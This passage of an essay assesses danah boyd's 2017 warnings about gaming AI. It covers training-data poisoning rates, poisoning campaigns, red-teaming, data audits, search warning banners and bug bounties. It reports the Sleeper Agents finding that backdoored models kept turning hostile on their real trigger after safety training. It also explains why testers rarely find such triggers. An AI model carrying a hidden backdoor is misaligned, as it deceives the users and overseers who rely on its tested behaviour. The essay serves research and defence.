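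| Poison as a share of training text | Increase before tuning | Increase after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Tuning on clean conversations removed most of the effect, and it removed more in larger models than in small ones. At the highest poisoning rate, the effect in the 65-million-parameter model fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. When the planted text had no labels marking the question and the answer, none of the effect remained in the largest model after tuning.

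The amounts in the table are also much larger than 250 comments. The largest model read about 52 billion tokens, so 0.1% is 52 million, or about 4,000 times the text of 250 average comments. Even the lowest rate corresponds to about 10,000 comments that got past every filter. boyd was right that cleaning misses some bad data, but on this evidence that data is more dangerous when it trains a model to respond to a rare phrase than when it is meant to change a common opinion.

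### Attempts outside research

boyd did not name the people she saw experimenting in 2017, but others have since announced such attempts themselves. Apart from propagandists such as John Mark Dougan, they include opponents of AI companies, who have little in common with the trolls she had been watching. In January 2024 a team at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free tool that lets artists alter their pictures almost invisibly, so that an image generator trained on them learns false associations. In January 2026 an anonymous group called Poison Fountain began asking website owners to feed faulty material to the crawlers that collect training data. These campaigns confirm that people want to poison training data, but they don't support boyd's claim that the same networks would move from search engines to models.

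Poison Fountain wants to damage AI systems in general, which is a much harder task than planting a backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, compared small language models trained on partly corrupted text with otherwise identical models trained on clean text. They measured how much worse the poisoned models predicted clean text, and the results roughly followed a power law:

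Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the share of the training text that is poisoned, and Δ is the relative rise in perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text. C and a are fitted to the results and vary with the model's size and the length of training. If a were 1, a tenth of the poison would do a tenth of the damage. Halder and colleagues proved that in a broad class of smooth models a should generally be 2, so that a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they spend much of the paper trying to explain why.

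The damage to a model's general quality depends on the share of poisoned documents in its training data, whatever the exact exponent, so every clean page a developer adds reduces the damage. A few hundred bad documents could plant a backdoor in a large model and leave its general quality almost unchanged. Campaigners who want to make models useless would have to supply a noticeable share of all the training data.

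They can get visible results much sooner from AI search summaries, which draw on current web pages. If a summary repeats an invented fact that someone posted a few days earlier, the system has retrieved the post, as the chatbots did with the falsehoods that Guerra and colleagues planted. The model behind the summary is unchanged, so a screenshot of the summary can't show that the invented fact reached the training data. To show that a campaign had changed a trained model, someone would have to turn off web search and compare a model trained before the campaign with one trained after it. Even then, other changes by the developer might explain the difference.

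## Would the remedies boyd proposed work?

Companies have adopted much of boyd's advice since 2017, and governments have made parts of it law. She asked for adversarial testing during development, audits of data sets, monitoring after release, a private way to report flaws, and invitations to "white hat trolls". Most of these measures work better against bad inputs than against bad training data, the danger she was warning about.

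### Attacking a system before release

Companies now call adversarial testing "red-teaming", after the military practice of having officers play the enemy. Testers try to make a model produce something it should refuse, and the developer then uses those failures to train the model. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, describes an early large exercise in which testers made almost 39,000 attempts. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to break, but the other kinds of model showed no such trend. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to conduct and document such testing.

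These testers will find a backdoor only if they happen to type its trigger. If the trigger is three tokens in a row from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^15 possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 32 years. Testing can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to turn hostile when a trigger appeared, searched for other prompts that set off the same behaviour, and trained the models to stop. The models stopped turning hostile in response to those prompts but still did so almost every time the real trigger appeared.

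The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists several other options for developers who have access to a model's internals, including cleaning the training data, reconstructing likely triggers and inspecting the finished model. Researchers developed many of these methods on image classifiers, which, unlike language models, have a short list of labels that can be checked one by one.

boyd's own example of hopeful research was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is a way to generate data and not a security test. A GAN consists of two neural networks that train together. The generator, G, turns random numbers z into something like a photograph. The discriminator, D, sees real training photographs x mixed with generated ones and estimates the probability that each is real. They compete over one quantity, which D tries to raise and G tries to lower:

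average of log D(x) + average of log(1 − D(G(z)))

Ideally, the generated photographs statistically match the training set, and the discriminator gives every photograph a probability of one half. The developer then usually keeps the generator and throws the discriminator away.

The discriminator counts an image as real if it comes from the training set. If an attacker has put stickers on 1% of the stop signs in that set, a perfect generator will put stickers on 1% of its own stop signs, and the discriminator will not reject them. boyd was right that one network tries to trick the other, but neither is trained to find vulnerabilities in a product. Adversarial training is closer to what she wanted. The developer alters pictures to fool the model, then trains the model on them with the correct labels. This helps against evasion attacks but does little against poisoned data.

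### Checking the data

An audit works best when the auditor already knows what to look for. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public list of billions of image links that developers had used to train image generators. Thiel compared the images with databases of known child abuse material and found more than 1,000 confirmed cases, and LAION withdrew the list. An auditor looking for planted comments that nobody has noticed yet has no comparable database to check against.

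Developers can instead remove whole sources or subjects. The Latvian company Tilde did both when it built a language model for 34 European languages, as Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe in *TildeOpen LLM*. Tilde first removed web domains known for spreading propaganda, many of them banned in the EU. The Russian text still contained a lot of anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so Tilde sorted it into 200 topics with a statistical method that groups words by how they occur together. It then deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

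This filter removes documents by topic, whatever opinion they express. A Russian journalist's report on war crimes in Ukraine uses much the same vocabulary as a Kremlin article denying them, so the filter would tend to delete both. It also covers only Russian, and a propagandist can publish in any of the other 33 languages. Bergmanis and colleagues report the share of documents removed but don't compare their model with one trained without the filter, so the benefit is unknown.

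Graf and colleagues, who traced planted comments through a developer's filters, propose checking where text came from. Software that extracts text from a page could remove the comments or evaluate them separately from the article. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They could also compare copies of a page from different dates and treat newly added comments as riskier. Website owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people post and flagging repetitive comments. Because a few platforms such as WordPress run a large share of the pages with comments, changing their default settings would reach many sites.

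Nobody has yet tested these proposals as a defence, but the estimate that an attacker must try about 190,000 pages gives an idea of how much they could help. If platforms cut the share of pages open to planted comments by 90%, the attacker would have to try ten times as many, or 1.9 million. But stripping out comments would also discard a lot of good text, since users' posts are the main content of a question-and-answer site. A check on newly added comments would flag every active discussion and miss poisoned text that was already there when the crawler first visited the page.

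If open projects publish their data and filters, outsiders can audit them, but attackers can also use them to test attacks in advance. Graf and colleagues also expect smaller languages to be easier to saturate. Tilde, for example, had about 10 million tokens of unique text in Latgalian, a language of eastern Latvia, so 250 comments of average length would make up roughly 0.1% of it. Tilde repeated that text more than twice in training to make up for its scarcity, and any planted comments in it would have been repeated as well.

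Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to take measures against data poisoning and evasion attacks where appropriate. It does not define how much protection is enough, and it does not cover ordinary chatbots or search engines. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

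### Watching a live system

boyd wanted companies to put as much effort into monitoring their systems as into building them. Google's warning banners are a rare case in which outsiders could check such monitoring. One type of banner says that nothing matches the search well, another that results are changing quickly, and a third that the results "may not have reliable information on this topic". The third is the one meant for low-quality data voids.

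Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, collected 1.4 million search queries that people on social media had urged others to look up, and ran them all in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. In each round, about 1% of the queries produced a banner, but nearly all of these were "no good match" banners. The warning about unreliable results appeared for 301 queries in the first round, 221 in the second and none in the third.

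These warnings were also unstable. In June 2024 the researchers repeated the 301 queries 73 times, about four and a half hours apart, and no two consecutive rounds produced warnings for exactly the same queries. Queries that restricted the search to one website never produced the warning, even when that website was Infowars. A manipulator could avoid the warning by telling followers to restrict their search for "deep state" to that site.

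Google may have stopped showing the warnings in August 2024, a few months before the US elections. Search results had not improved enough to justify dropping the warnings, since the average quality score of the websites returned had risen only from 0.782 to 0.792, on a scale where the worst sites score 0. Many queries that had once triggered a warning, including one about parasitic "vril lizards", still led to poor sources.

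To estimate how many voids Google had missed, Robertson and colleagues trained a model to predict the warning from a query and its results. It classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of results pages as low-quality data voids, 29 to 58 times as many as had carried the warning. The model was trained on Google's own erratic decisions, so its classifications may be unreliable, but a simple cut-off based on the quality of the websites gave a similar range, 0.63% to 0.83%. Neither range describes ordinary searching, because the queries came from people trying to send others to particular results.

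The study did not measure whether the warnings changed anyone's mind. Earlier experiments it cites suggest that warnings generally help people judge poor results, although one found that a notice about a source's unknown reputation slightly reduced trust in accurate sources. People who read only a chatbot's answer never see a banner on a results page, and the chatbots that Guerra and colleagues tested usually added no warning.

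### Letting outsiders in

Software companies have long run bug bounties, which pay people to report a flaw privately before anyone exploits it. OpenAI opened one in April 2023 but excluded prompts that get past a model's safety rules, saying these are not separate bugs that someone can simply fix. In August 2024 Anthropic offered testers up to $15,000 for a method that defeats its safeguards across many subjects. So the incentive boyd found missing now exists for some flaws. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues still judged that flaw reporting was far less developed for AI than for ordinary software. They called for standard report forms, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a way to send one report to every company it affects.

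That last proposal matters most for poisoning, because no single company is responsible for the whole route. A blog accepts the comment, Common Crawl copies the page and several developers train on the copy. A developer who learns about the poison afterwards may have to retrain the model from scratch, which is much harder than patching software.

Golebiewski and boyd called data voids a "security vulnerability", but a search company also can't fill one by itself if nobody has written anything reliable on the topic. The two advised product teams and held events where comedians, other content creators and civil society groups worked on new material for particular voids. In a 2024 essay for Data & Society, boyd recalled that many product teams had tried to fix the problem, but gave no figures for what they achieved.

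boyd credited the idea of inviting white hat trolls to Matt Goerzen, a colleague, and two public events came close to it. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes for finding bias in the software that cropped pictures on its site. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, generated variations of faces and showed that the software favoured slim, young and light-skinned ones. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, more than 2,000 people spent a weekend attacking language models from several companies.

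Both events gave participants a finished model but no access to its training data. To test the whole route from planted text to trained model, a well-meaning troll would have to put the text on the public web, where real readers and other companies' crawlers would find it. Graf and colleagues posted only on their own test sites for this reason. Guerra and colleagues did publish on the live web, but chose falsehoods too trivial to hurt anyone. Invited trolls can therefore test retrieval fairly realistically, but a realistic test of poisoning could do some of the damage it is meant to prevent.

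### Who decides what counts as gaming?

Someone has to decide which behaviour each of these defences should stop. boyd said that people game systems "for fun, profit, politics, ideology, and power", and her examples ranged from a protest against a senator to white supremacist adverts. A filter that treated these examples alike would block the protest as well as the adverts.

Petre, Duffy and Hund (2019), in *"Gaming the System"*, argued that platforms draw the line between acceptable promotion and gaming to serve their own interests, while presenting themselves as guardians of fairness. Malte Ziewitz reached a related conclusion in *Rethinking Gaming* (2019), where he found that search engine optimisation consultants had no fixed boundary between improving a page and cheating, and had to keep working out where it lay. The book *Algorithms of Resistance* has chapters on gaming the boss, culture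 and politics, which it discusses in terms of power and resistance. A company may regard a delivery rider who tricks its app into offering better jobs as a cheat, while other riders consider this sensible.

A company could reply that it judges only methods, and bans fake accounts and hidden payments whoever uses them. That rule works well for several of boyd's cases. It would allow thousands of real people to link to Dan Savage's site and forbid the sock puppets behind Pizzagate. But it would also have allowed weev's adverts, which used Twitter's own tools in the ordinary way. To stop them, Twitter had to object to their content, which meant making the political judgement the rule was supposed to avoid.

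Manipulators can exploit that judgement too. At a congressional hearing in September 2018, Facebook and Twitter faced accusations of anti-conservative bias. Later that month, in *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism*, boyd (2018) called the story "a stunt, architected by media manipulators" to put pressure on the companies. If she was right, complaints about unfair filtering are another signal people can game. But some of these complaints are sincere, and a company that dismisses them all confirms the suspicion of bias. Phillips (2024), in *Weirder Oxygen and Weirder Amplification*, observes that many conservatives see anyone who uses the word "disinformation" as a liberal opponent. boyd had warned in 2017 that campaigns against fake news could look like a claim to decide what counts as knowledge.

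Another objection is that better engineering doesn't address the underlying social problem. A co-author of Data & Society's 2017 report on media manipulation had blamed social platforms in 2016, but revised that view in the institute's *What Happened to Far-Right Disinformation?* (2024). *What Happened* still gives platforms some of the blame, but argues that far-right stories succeed because they play on prejudices Americans already hold, and that politicians and cable news do much of the spreading. On this view, even a perfect search engine would still have users who wanted to believe the stories.

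The objection is strong where manipulation works by persuading people. It barely applies to backdoors, because a model that has learned to respond to a trigger does so regardless of what its users believe. The restaurant owner's fake reviews don't depend on prejudice either, so engineers can reduce both kinds of attack without waiting for American politics to improve.

### boyd's later views

In 2017 boyd had called for "technical antibodies", but by August 2024 she had become more doubtful that engineers could fix the problem, which she still thought was real. Her essay for Data & Society described data voids as a "sociotechnical exploitation", meaning that they arise from the way people, habits, technology and companies depend on one another. A search engine becomes powerful because people rely on it, and that power attracts manipulators. When the company blocks one trick, they find another.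 She wrote that this cycle makes a stable and healthy system nearly impossible.

She also thought that as anger at technology companies grew, critics began to blame the algorithms and lost interest in the people exploiting them. Policymakers then demanded algorithms that would not radicalise anyone, an approach boyd and María Angel call "techno-legal solutionism". boyd objected that this exaggerates how much content alone changes people and neglects the loneliness that makes some of them receptive. Another essay published the same day, Data & Society's *Building Trust to Counter Misinformation* (2024), also emphasised context but made almost the opposite complaint about blame, that the usual vocabulary puts responsibility on bad actors and ignores the conditions in which rumours thrive.

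Much of boyd's research in these years was about government statistics. *A Sociology of Dragons* (boyd and Doyuran, 2025), an interview from November 2024, covers the four years she spent inside the US Census Bureau studying what makes data legitimate. She used that research in *The State's Politics of "Fake Data"* (Liu and boyd, 2026), which compares the 2020 census with records of volunteering in a northern Chinese city. Chinese officials padded attendance figures and used an app to erase rubbish from a photograph meant to prove a clean-up. American officials altered individual ages because too many people report ages ending in 0 or 5, and the changes made the overall statistics more accurate.

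Liu and boyd conclude that "all data are fake, but some are useful", and that one should judge data by whether they suit a purpose. They did not study attacks on training data, so their work can't be used to confirm boyd's 2017 warning. But it suggests that the data audits boyd called for would be harder to carry out. In April 2025, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency announced that people with birth dates in the future were claiming unemployment benefits. Officials had created those records as placeholders to help fight fraud. An automated audit of a training set could make the same mistake if nobody had recorded why odd entries were there. Liu and boyd want agencies to record where data came from and how they were revised. Such records would also help developers distinguish planted text from text that is merely strange.

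In another 2026 paper, *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, Vertesi, boyd and colleagues argue that critics and policymakers keep pursuing "decoys", debates that seem to hold the AI industry to account but leave its wealth and power untouched. Their argument concerns the people who fund and build AI, whereas the 2017 talk asked builders to defend their systems against outsiders. One could extend the argument to the talk's remedies, since a company might test, audit and monitor its models exactly as boyd recommended and still not be accountable to anyone for what it builds.
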